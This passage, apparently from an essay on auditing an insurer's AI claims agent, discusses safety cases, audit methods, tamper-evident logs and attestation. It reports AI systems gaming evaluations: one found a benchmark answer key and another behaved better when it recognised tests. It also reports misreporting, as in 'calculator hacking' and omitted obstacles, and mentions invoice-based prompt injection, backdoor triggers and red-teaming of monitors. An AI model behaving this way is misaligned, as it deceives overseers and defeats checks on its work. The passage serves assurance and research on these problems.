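Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in the frameworks that govern their most capable models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published safety case templates and sketches. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that a model cannot cause severe harm this way if it lacks the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation, and supported this with tests of both. In October 2025 Anthropic argued in a pilot report that the risk of sabotage by its deployed models was very low, and METR, an independent evaluation group, reviewed the report.

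Feakins and colleagues at York think AI developers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. In their view, AI safety cases mostly rely on testing a finished model and finding no dangerous behaviour. They also found one template in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why that evidence is sufficient.

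The criticism is largely fair. The argument that a model is incapable of harm weakens as models become more capable, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. But AI developers have less control over what training produces than aircraft engineers have over a turbine blade, so AI safety will probably have to rely more on tests than aircraft safety does for some time.

A more practical difficulty is that the insurer buys its model from someone else. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) says that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model as a component, but that developers do not currently provide one. The paper uses the example of a fictional robotics company whose AI agent writes code. The company's argument that it could shut the agent down in time faced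 three challenges: the delay between detecting a problem and responding, growth in the model's capabilities during the period the case covered, and code already inside robots that customers had bought. The insurer faces similar challenges. For example, stopping the claims agent does not recall the refusals it has already sent to hospitals.

### The Nimrod Review and paper safety

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence a few years earlier. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review, reported in 2009 that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork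 and left many of the hazards unresolved. QinetiQ, the company acting as independent adviser, supported the safety case without checking it properly.

The episode supports the main objection to safety cases, which is that the people who write them are trying to persuade. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may stop looking once the document is convincing. Feakins and colleagues call the result "paper safety". They also discuss the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who worries that safety cases distort developers' thinking and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, instead of defending a decision the developer has already made.

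That reply describes good practice but gives nobody a reason to follow it. Independent challenge does more to encourage it, provided the challengers look for faults. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026; corresponding author Stephen Barrett) gives an example. Each reviewer first read Google DeepMind's case alone and noted concerns, which reduces the risk of one confident colleague steering everyone. The team then checked the logic and built its own model of the system. Separate groups weighed the evidence and searched for counterclaims, including in other published research.

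The other safeguard is to record counter-evidence. If the insurer logs every defeater, who raised it and how the team dealt with it, an examiner can see what the team knew and check whether it dismissed anything too easily. Some AI researchers would also have reviewers consider a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Even so, the idea seems worth trying, because people who have to argue that a system is dangerous have a reason to look for defeaters that its builders would rather not find.

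Neither safeguard helps if the person approving the system doesn't understand the argument. Barrett and colleagues warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent without anyone having understood them. They propose that the decision-maker make a personal statement, with evidence that he or she can explain the safety case, reason from it, predict what the system will do, challenge the argument and revise it. In the statement, the decision-maker would also list what he or she doesn't understand and say whether it matters. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of this understanding but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

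The claims agent's examiner could try a simple version before the board approves travel claims. The examiner could ask the responsible executive what would happen to a request sent in Turkish at three in the morning, then send one to a copy of the live system and compare the result with the executive's answer. The examiner should also read the log of defeaters. If the insurer has closed every defeater without changing the agent, the safety case may be no better than the Nimrod's.

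## Where the comparison with financial audit fails

Safety cases come from engineering, but most of the other methods an examiner would use on the claims agent come from financial audit. People who work in AI assurance disagree about how far the comparison with financial audit holds, and about whether a conclusion on an AI system can deserve the trust investors place in an audit opinion.

### The case for the comparison

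Shea Brown of BABL AI, a firm that audits AI systems, defends the comparison in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026). Critics usually object that AI systems are more complex and changeable than balance sheets. Brown accepts this, but replies that the logic of an audit depends on the relationship between a claim, the evidence for it and an independent opinion, not on what the auditor examines. ISAE 3000 already sets out that relationship, so Brown sees no reason to invent new rules on independence, evidence and reporting.

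The EU's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms, was an early test of this view. The European Commission based its audit method on ISAE 3000 and required reasonable assurance. According to Brown, the auditors handled procedural questions well, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk. They struggled to judge how the algorithms behaved, because they had few agreed criteria and had to devise their own.

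Accountants made a similar case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency that reported on AI accountability in March 2024. The report's chapter *Financial Assurance* (2024) quotes the accounting firm PwC calling financial reporting a "valuable skeleton and helpful scaffolding" for AI. Some respondents wanted an oversight board to assess AI auditors' qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest. Some also wanted listed companies to assess their controls over AI every year and have an auditor attest to the result, as they already do for financial reporting.

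PwC and BABL AI would both gain work from these proposals, but their argument is sound up to a point. An insurer, its examiner and its policyholders are related in much the same way as a company, its auditor and its investors. But financial audit took a long time to earn trust. PwC described the system around financial reporting as a "child of crisis", because the stock market crash of 1929 led to the first audit requirements for American public companies, and the collapse of Enron in the early 2000s led to tougher ones.

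An independent opinion is also only as good as the evidence behind it. Brown concedes that criteria for AI systems remain unsettled, and that nobody has agreed how many outputs are enough to sample when they vary from run to run. Machine decisions differ from accounts in six ways that show how much work remains, some of which goes beyond writing better criteria.

### Judgements have no matching record

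In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction goes into at least two accounts. When the insurer pays £640 for a stolen bicycle, its claims costs rise by £640 and its cash falls by the same amount. If the books don't balance, someone has made a mistake. The insurer's bank also keeps its own record of the payment and has no reason to falsify it to help the insurer.

These records prove that the insurer paid £640, but not that the policy covered the bicycle. A wrongful refusal leaves even less evidence, because no money moves and the books still balance.

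Accounts contain judgements too. The insurer has to estimate what it will pay on open claims, and no bank can confirm the figure, but the auditor can compare last year's estimate with what the insurer went on to pay. If the agent wrongly refuses a claim and the claimant gives up, however, no later event shows that the refusal was wrong.

The best remedy is to use the claims specialists' independent answers as the missing record. The examiner can reduce the specialists' work by separating facts from judgement. For example, a plumber can confirm the date and price of a repair, so the specialists need only decide whether the policy covers it.

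This check is still weaker than a bank reconciliation. A bookkeeper can balance every entry, but deciding all 400,000 claims again would take the 91 handlers the agent replaced. The specialists disagree with each other on some claims, whereas two banks rarely disagree about whether £640 was paid.

### One mistake can affect thousands of claims

Because the agent tends to repeat its mistakes, an examiner can also learn less from a sample. Suppose the insurer's engineers supply 300 test claims, 50 variations on each of six scenarios, and the agent gets them all right. The rule of three would put its error rate below 1%. But an agent that handles one burst-pipe claim correctly will probably handle the other 49 variations correctly too, so they add little evidence.

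Survey statisticians measure this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of claims in each group. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are always the same. With groups of 50 and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.2, or 10.8. The 300 claims therefore provide only as much information as about 28 independent ones (300 ÷ 10.8). The highest error rate consistent with the clean result, at 95% confidence, rises from 1% to about 10%.

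This is an approximation, because the formula describes how grouping widens the margin of error around an average and is less exact for a sample with no errors. The examiner also can't measure the correlation from such a sample, because it has no errors that could show clustering. The 0.2 would have to come from earlier tests in which the agent made mistakes.

*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) also warns that test results may be clustered. It recommends the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the results, here by whole tasks and contexts. This works when the results contain some errors, but if they contain none, neither will any new sample, and the estimated uncertainty will wrongly be zero.

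For a conclusion about 2026, the examiner can avoid the problem by drawing individual claims at random from the whole year. If the claims have to come in groups, many small groups are better than a few large ones. With 150 pairs, the design effect is only 1.2, so the 300 claims give as much information as 250 drawn individually. With groups of 50, the examiner would need about 65 groups, or 3,250 claims, to restore the 1% limit.

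A random sample can still miss a fault that affects a small group. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses all 1,200 claims that depend on a clause about frozen pipes. This fault produces an error rate of 0.3%, well within the board's limit, and a random sample of 299 claims would have about a 41% chance of including none of these claims. Because the agent is consistent, an examiner can test it clause by clause. If the policy has 60 clauses, checking five claims on each would probably expose any clause that the agent always misreads. The same test would have revealed less about the 91 handlers, who might each have misread a different clause.

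### The system can change the day after the report

The board mainly wants to know whether the agent should keep its authority in 2027, but a conclusion about the agent's decisions in 2026 describes only that year. The insurer's 2026 accounts have the same limit, and investors still use old accounts to judge the future, even though companies can deteriorate quickly. But a company's whole business rarely changes overnight, whereas one new instruction could change how the agent decides every claim from the next morning.

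A model's behaviour can change even without a new release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases of the GPT-5 series. For the typical kind of misbehaviour they tracked, the rate varied more within a release than between releases, although the largest changes came with new releases. They caution that OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions during this period, so they can't attribute the variation to users alone. Whatever the cause, an examiner needs more than a model's name to identify the system that was tested.

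The examiner can limit the conclusion to a particular version of the model, instructions, tools and permissions. If the insurer changes the agent 12 times a year, checking 299 claims for each version means checking 3,588 claims a year. If two specialists each spent five minutes on every claim, this would take about 600 hours, which would be feasible for a large insurer. The insurer would also need to agree in advance which changes require a fresh examination.

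Even so, each version would have to decide some real claims before the examiner could sample its decisions. A conclusion that covers named versions over a stated period is well supported but narrow, and the board would be wrong to read it as approval of later versions.

### Errors that cancel in money but not in harm

Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 2,000 claims and wrongly pays another 2,000, and the average claim in both groups is £800. The insurer has kept £1.6 million it owed and paid out the same amount in error. Its total claims cost is correct, and an investor who reads the accounts has not been misled about it. But 2,000 customers have gone without money they were entitled to, and the wrong payments to other people don't make up for that.

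Management's statement about effectiveness adds the two kinds of error together instead of subtracting one from the other, so they don't cancel out. But the total could still fall in a year when wrongful refusals rose, if the other kind of error fell by more.

To fix this, the board should set a separate limit for each kind of error, such as 5 in every 1,000 decisions, and the examiner should report on each separately. The same random sample can test both limits. It would need 598 claims with no errors of either kind, twice as many as before, because each limit is half the old one.

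Accounting gives no way to weigh errors that harm customers in hardship against errors that benefit fraudsters, because it counts a pound the same in both cases.

### The examined system may recognise a test

Companies tidy up before an audit, which is one reason auditors make unannounced visits, but a ledger doesn't change when an auditor opens it. An AI model may detect signs that a case is artificial and respond differently. This is called evaluation awareness, and it can occur even if everyone at the insurer is honest.

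AI models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote during a test, "I'd prefer if we were just honest about what's happening." In a later case described by Vishwarupe and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 noticed that the questions in a web research test looked like a benchmark, guessed which one it was, found the answer key and used it.

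Recent evidence suggests that the problem is growing. OpenAI's November safety report on its newest models, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's summary, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). In December, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute reported that many of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

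Vishwarupe and colleagues define the resulting gap as:

ED = P_T − P_D

The evaluation differential (ED) is the rate of some behaviour in conditions that resemble a test (P_T) minus its rate in conditions that resemble ordinary use (P_D). Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 0.5% of test claims but 1.5% of real ones. The differential is then minus one percentage point, and the agent meets a 1% limit in the test but exceeds it in use.

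Averaging more results does not show whether an agent behaves differently when a claim looks like a test. One agent might get none of the claims that look like tests wrong and 2% of those that look real, while another gets 1% of each kind wrong. If half the claims are of each kind, both agents have an average error rate of 1%. The examiner has to measure the two kinds separately to tell the agents apart.

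If a test shows that instructions hidden in an invoice can fool the agent, that finding holds even if the agent recognised the test. An estimate of how often this happens is less reliable. A claim that the agent rarely deceives anyone is the least reliable, because a model could suppress deception during a test and resume it afterwards. OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research found some evidence of this. When they suppressed a model's reasoning about being tested, its covert misbehaviour increased.

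Financial auditors sample past decisions, which avoids part of the problem of evaluation awareness. When the examiner samples last year's claims, the agent has already decided them with no way to tell which ones the examiner would choose, so the sample measures how the agent behaved at work. Evaluation awareness is mainly a problem for constructed tests, such as trials before release and the simulated hospital requests in the travel safety case.

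#### Replaying real cases

The best way to fix those tests is to build them from real cases. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, kept everything up to a user's latest message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then asked a separate model to judge whether each conversation was a test. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, but only 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

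Replays also helped to predict misbehaviour, though less reliably. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at how the model had behaved in use. On average, the replays did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model, but they did better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by at least half. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

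For the insurer, the examiner could replay 2026 claims through a new version of the agent before release. The replay would need the policy database as it stood on the day of each claim, and a simulated payment system so that no money moved. Williams and colleagues found such simulation hard but possible. When they gave a simulator enough information about the original work, another model's accuracy at distinguishing simulated results from real ones fell to little better than chance.

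The examiner can also check whether the agent mentions tests more often during examinations than in ordinary work. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a developer who made this comparison and found similar levels in both settings, except in tests of attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Vishwarupe and colleagues report that Anthropic found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the tester measured.

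A test can still be a fair guide to how a model behaves in real use even if the model suspects it is being tested. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that if a strange task makes a model suspicious in a test, it would probably do so in real use too. An odd claim is therefore less of a problem than an odd setting, such as a customer database that contains only one customer.

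None of this is enough to provide assurance against rare and serious harm. A failure that occurs once in 10 million cases will probably not appear in a million replays. A constructed test can make the failure more likely, but the model may detect the test and behave differently. Letting the model cause real harm as a test would defeat the purpose of assurance.

### A stated reason may not be the real one

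An auditor who finds an odd payment asks the clerk to explain it. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) warned that auditors used to questioning people would find it hard to question automated systems, especially those that kept no record of their reasons. With language models the problem is almost the reverse, because the claims agent can produce a fluent reason for every refusal, but that reason may have little to do with why it refused.

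Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers added a hint suggesting an answer to a question. The models usually chose the suggested answer, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. When a trigonometry problem included a hint that the answer was 4, one model wrote several steps of invented arithmetic ending in 4. An analysis of its internal workings showed that it had started from the hint and worked backwards.

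Those models date from 2025, and the figures do not measure today's systems. Researchers have also cautioned that tests with hints can overstate the problem, as Barez and colleagues acknowledge. An explanation can be faithful without mentioning every step, provided it includes the important causes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) notes that models trained to reason are more faithful than others, though far from perfect. But *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that concepts that influenced a model's answer did not always appear in its written reasoning.

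For a claimant, a false reason can be worse than no reason. Suppose the agent refuses to pay for a water leak because it once noted that the plumber is unreliable, but the refusal letter says that the damage was gradual. The claimant will appeal with proof that the pipe burst suddenly, and nobody will look at the note.

#### Changing the facts to test the reason

The examiner can test the stated reason by changing the file. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes this approach for language models in general. In one example, a model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time and gave the show's popularity as the reason. The researchers classed this explanation as missing the cause.

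For the water claim, the examiner would add clear evidence that the pipe burst suddenly, then rerun the claim several times to allow for chance. If the agent still refuses, its stated reason probably wasn't decisive. The examiner would then restore the original file and change only the plumber's name. If the agent pays, the note is the likely cause of the refusal.

This test can miss a genuine reason. If the agent had two good reasons to refuse, removing one would change nothing. The examiner also has to think of the right fact to change, and few people would start with the plumber's name. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model takes a hidden shortcut but gives a coherent explanation, only an analysis of its internal workings can reveal that the explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer. The insurer buys its model from a supplier, so it probably can't provide the access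 this requires.

#### When an agent misreports its actions

Agents can also misrepresent what they did. In the calculator hacking that Williams and colleagues studied, the model presented a calculation as a web search. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work.

Ordinary audit practice deals fairly well with an agent's account of its own actions, because the rule against relying only on what staff say can apply equally to the agent. If the agent reports that it checked a policy, the database should have a record of the request. But logs can show only what the agent did, not why the model preferred one answer to another.

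### Which differences can be repaired

Better technique can deal with correlated errors and with errors whose monetary effects cancel out. The examiner needs a wider spread of claims, larger samples and separate counts, which cost more but require no new science.

The examiner can conclude less than a financial auditor can, because the machine's decisions have no matching record to check them against and the system changes quickly. The report should limit its conclusion to named versions and a stated period, and explain that the error rate depends on specialists' judgement of a sample. A board can still use such a report, as long as it doesn't assume the error rate can be confirmed against an outside record, as a bank balance can.

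No known method can prove that a model behaves the same when nobody is testing it, or that its stated reasons are complete. Tests can expose either problem, but a clean result can't rule it out. Brown's argument falls short here because better criteria would not make the evidence more reliable. These limits matter least for management's statement about effectiveness, since the examiner can compare real decisions with the specialists' answers and ignore the agent's explanations. They matter most for the safety statement, which depends on tests because nobody can wait for enough real deaths to measure the risk.

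## Access and evidence that the examined party cannot arrange

All the methods described so far depend on the examiner seeing the real claims agent and its real decisions and logs. The insurer controls access to all of these. It may show the examiner very little, and a dishonest manager could substitute an agent, decisions or logs that look better than the real ones.

### What each kind of access can support

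| Access | What the examiner can establish | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public outputs, such as refusal letters and published complaints | Some customers received wrong decisions | How common the errors are |
| Queries to a copy of the agent | How the copy decides the claims the examiner submits | Whether customers get the same agent, and how it handles claims nobody thought to submit |
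| Logs and documents | What the insurer recorded about each decision, version and approval | Whether the records are complete and true |
| Model internals | Some weaknesses that queries would miss | Whether the insurer's controls would contain them |
| Staff and live systems | How people and controls perform in practice | Anything that well-informed staff agree to hide |

Researchers call the ability to submit queries and see the answers "black-box" access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system. Queries are also easy to repeat. The paper also says that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice, but that is true only if the examiner queries the system that customers use and the model responds as it would outside a test.

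Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have "white-box" access to a model's weights (the numbers set by training) and internal activity. They say auditors should also have "outside-the-box" access to code, documents, data and the developer's own test results.

Their main argument is that queries alone cannot guarantee a model's behaviour, because there are far too many possible inputs to test. Suppose the claims agent pays any claim whose invoice contains one odd string of characters. An examiner could submit a million ordinary invoices without discovering this. With access to the model's weights, the examiner can calculate how small changes to an invoice would affect the answer, and use that to search for failures. The examiner can also retrain the model slightly to see whether an ability its developer suppressed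 comes back.

Queries also make it hard to examine the parts of a system separately. If the agent rejects a forged invoice, the examiner may not know whether the model spotted the forgery or a separate filter did, which matters if the filter later fails.

*Black box auditing is fine* (mathbabe, 2024), by a working algorithm auditor, disputes that audits need access to a system's internals. The auditor uses all the available historical data, which shows how a system treated real people. On this view, an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and engineers should find the cause.

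The working auditor is right about effectiveness, which the examiner can measure from past decisions. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on safety, which depends partly on claims that nobody has submitted yet. An examiner without access to the model's weights can still use attacks developed through white-box work on openly available models, since these often succeed against closed ones.

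Companies can give outsiders deep access. In a pilot described in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026), two researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. They had access to code, documents and about a dozen staff, and found several gaps. *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since said it fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but that METR has not evaluated this.

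### How a company can arrange the evidence

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and turned the full emissions controls on only during them, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* reports that the software relied on clues such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running.

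The fraud came to light after researchers at West Virginia University found that emissions on the road differed from those in laboratory tests, as the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have exposed it. Volkswagen at first denied using such software. It later agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion in penalties over about 590,000 vehicles in the United States, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*.

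AI models can behave differently under test without anyone intending it, but Volkswagen designed its software to do so. A dishonest insurer could do the same by sending claims from the examiner's account to a better model. An insurer could also get the same result by accident if its engineers built the test copy from the newest version while the old one was still handling customers' claims.

#### A different model

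*Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) studies the case of a company that shows auditors a fairer model than the one it uses. It measures fairness by disparate impact, which is one group's rate of favourable decisions divided by another's. A value of 1 means equal rates, and regulators often use 0.8 as the minimum.

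In one simulation, a company's real model scored only 0.24 when comparing women with men, against a threshold of 0.8. The company could meet the threshold by showing the auditor a version that changed about 32% of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones. An auditor who could query only that version could not detect the deception, however many queries they made.

The remedy is to compare the test results with a source the company doesn't control, which is how Volkswagen was exposed. The second source can be imperfect. In the simulation, it gave people's first names but not their gender, and the auditor could infer gender from the names with 94.2% accuracy. By cross-checking 127 of 750 queries, the auditor detected the manipulation 70% of the time. The auditor has to measure the second source's accuracy independently, because a company that supplied the figure could understate it and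 pass off its manipulation as noise.

The claims examiner could compare the test copy's decisions with those in letters obtained directly from customers. If running the copy twice changes 3% of outcomes by chance, about six of 200 claims should differ from the letters. If 20 differ, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the examiner should ask which version produced the letters and what information it used.

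The company could also switch models after the audit (*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, 2024). *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes that a single audit cannot prevent harmful changes afterwards. The examiner should therefore repeat the comparison during the year, on dates the insurer doesn't know in advance.

#### Chosen cases

A company can also leave its model unchanged and choose which cases the auditor sees. In *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, Lafargue, Laurindo Monteiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a supervisor with access to all the data would notice. The supervisor used seven statistical tests to check whether the company's sample was representative.

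On a bank account fraud dataset, the true fairness ratio was 0.35. A manipulated sample containing 10% of the data scored a perfect 1.00 and passed all seven tests. When the sample had to contain 20% of the data, the highest undetected score was 0.80, which would still meet the usual minimum. This dataset was unusually easy to manipulate because only about 1% of cases were positive, so a few changes had a large effect. On an employment dataset, the company could raise the ratio only from 0.30 to 0.37 without detection.

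Lafargue and colleagues recommend larger samples and several tests of representativeness, but their most useful advice is to limit the company's freedom to choose the sample. If the insurer hands over the full list of claims before the examiner draws the sample, it can't remove an awkward claim once it learns that the examiner has selected it.

#### Edited records

Prosecutors charged Volkswagen with obstruction of justice for destroying documents, according to the Oman Observer's *VW pleads guilty, pays $4.3bn in US dieselgate*. An insurer's administrator could do similar damage with one command, for example by changing the time of an approval to before the refusal letter. Sampling from the altered log would not reveal the change.

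### The four AI Assurance Levels

Examinations differ in how much deception they can detect, and readers need to know how much the examiner has ruled out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of companies that develop the most advanced models.

**AAL-1** takes a few weeks to a few months. Auditors query several versions of one system and receive a limited amount of internal information. They largely assume that the company is telling the truth. They can rule out obvious failures, such as dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, but not deliberate concealment. Volkswagen's cars would probably have passed this kind of examination. According to the proposal, the work would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, and some professions would not consider it thorough enough to call an audit.

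An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs about $1 million or more. Auditors get partial access to the model's internals, read internal records, interview staff and repeat some of the company's tests. They also check that the model they tested is the one in use. These checks can expose carelessness and selective reporting in the areas they cover, but the auditors still assume that those areas are representative and that the company isn't actively deceiving them.

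At AAL-3, auditors work with the company for years. They have full access to its models, can examine any decision or process, and monitor the systems continuously. They should be able to detect most concealment, including large training runs that the company hasn't disclosed. They have to assume that their monitoring tools work and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

**AAL-4** is for readers who think the company will cheat if it can. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, check the hardware for tampering and use logs that reveal alterations. The remaining risks are entirely new methods of evasion and unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography. In January 2026 the proposal described AAL-3 as very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. It suggested that, with enough investment, AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, at a cost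 of several million dollars a year.

An assurance level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The cost and timing estimates are rough, and the scheme is too demanding for most companies that only use AI. But the insurer's board can adopt its best feature by asking the examiner to state what kinds of dishonesty the examination would have missed.

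### A log that reveals later edits

A hash function turns a record of any length into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and even a tiny change gives a different code. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's code from that entry and the previous code, so each code depends on every earlier entry.

In a simplified version that a reader can check by hand, each code is the last three digits of the number obtained by adding the payment in pounds to 7 times the previous code. Suppose the agent makes three payments, and the second, for £2,400, breaks the £2,000 limit. Someone later changes that entry to £1,900.

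| Entry | Original calculation | Original code | Calculation after the edit | New code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1: £640 | 0 × 7 + 640 = 640 | 640 | 0 × 7 + 640 = 640 | 640 |
| 2: £2,400, changed to £1,900 | 640 × 7 + 2,400 = 6,880 | 880 | 640 × 7 + 1,900 = 6,380 | 380 |
| 3: £900 | 880 × 7 + 900 = 7,060 | 060 | 380 × 7 + 900 = 3,560 | 560 |

The third code changes from 060 to 560 although nobody touched the third payment. If the insurer sent the examiner 060 on the day, the examiner can recalculate the chain and see that someone has altered the log.

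The examiner has to keep that code somewhere the insurer cannot reach. Otherwise the person who changed the payment could recalculate every later code, and the log would look consistent. Someone could also alter an entry before the insurer sends the code, so sending it hourly is safer than sending it monthly.

The toy function is too weak for real use, because changing the payment to £1,400 would leave the second code at 880 and the edit would go unnoticed. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which are designed to make finding such a match impractical. They are also fast enough that an ordinary laptop could hash 400,000 short entries in seconds.

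An intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the examiner received the code. If the agent records that it checked a photograph it never opened, the chain will preserve the false entry. It also can't reveal a decision that the software never logged. The examiner still has to check the log against other records.

### Proving which model made the decision

Hardware attestation can help show that the deployed model is the one the examiner tested. When the machine starts, it calculates a hash of the software and model it has loaded. A secure processor signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner should not be able to extract. The examiner checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the tested version.

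The hash has to cover the agent's instructions and permissions as well as the model. Otherwise the insurer could add "if in doubt, refuse" to the instructions and still pass the check. The insurer could also send difficult claims to a second machine that the examiner doesn't know about. To prevent this, the payment and letter systems should accept instructions only from machines that pass the check.

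The protected mode that attestation relies on need not slow a model much. In 2024 Phala Network, which sells this kind of computing, measured a slowdown of less than 7% for most language-model queries on NVIDIA's H100 processors. But the protection can fail when someone has physical access to the machine. In 2025 academic researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000 to extract signing keys from Intel and AMD systems. An attacker can use such keys to forge an attestation. This is a serious weakness if the examiner uses attestation to check the machine's owner, who has physical access to it.

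A zero-knowledge proof relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The model's supplier first publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights without revealing them. After the model makes a decision, the supplier produces a proof that those weights produced that decision from the input the model was given. The examiner can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

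Producing the proof takes much longer than running the model. zkLLM, a system that University of Waterloo researchers published in 2024, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights. At 15 minutes each, proving one run for each of the agent's 1,100 daily decisions would take 275 hours of computing a day, or about 12 machines running continuously. The agent probably runs its model many times per claim, and its model may be much larger, but newer methods may be faster.

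The examiner could reduce the proving time by asking for proofs of only 299 randomly chosen decisions, which would take about 75 hours at one run per decision. The log would have to contain a fixed record of the inputs and outputs before the supplier learned which decisions the examiner had chosen. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues add that current regulation does not support zero-knowledge proofs, so an examiner may have to rely on simpler comparisons for now.

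Neither attestation nor a proof can show that a decision was right. If the approved model misreads the water-damage clause, both will correctly confirm that the approved model refused the claim. They also can't show whether the photographs the model received were genuine.

### Confidentiality and the model's supplier

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. A leaked model could cost its developer a lot of money and help criminals misuse it, and the insurer's claim files contain medical and financial details. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run white-box tests remotely but not copy the weights. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock model, then submit them to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could use a secure room at the developer's premises, much as nuclear inspectors work on site. Contracts and professional penalties would discourage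 leaks, as they do in financial audit.

The developer's own employees already have much of this access, and some later join competitors. Casper and colleagues therefore argue that auditors need not add much to the existing risk. The argument is persuasive for a small team under strict controls, but less so if dozens of customers each send their own examiner.

The examiner should also keep its tests secret. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends secure environments in which the company can neither watch nor influence the auditors' work. If the insurer's engineers can read the examiner's test claims, they can correct the agent's answers to those claims without fixing the underlying fault.

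The insurer cannot give the examiner access to the supplier's model that it doesn't have itself. Its contract should require the supplier to:

- give notice before changing the model, and keep the old version available for comparison;
- retain the records needed to identify which version handled each claim;
- report relevant incidents;
- let the insurer's examiner test the deployed version and inspect agreed evidence under confidentiality terms.

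The supplier could also commission one examination of the model and share the report with all its customers. That would save work and limit the number of people with access, but the examination would not cover the insurer's instructions, data or payment permissions.

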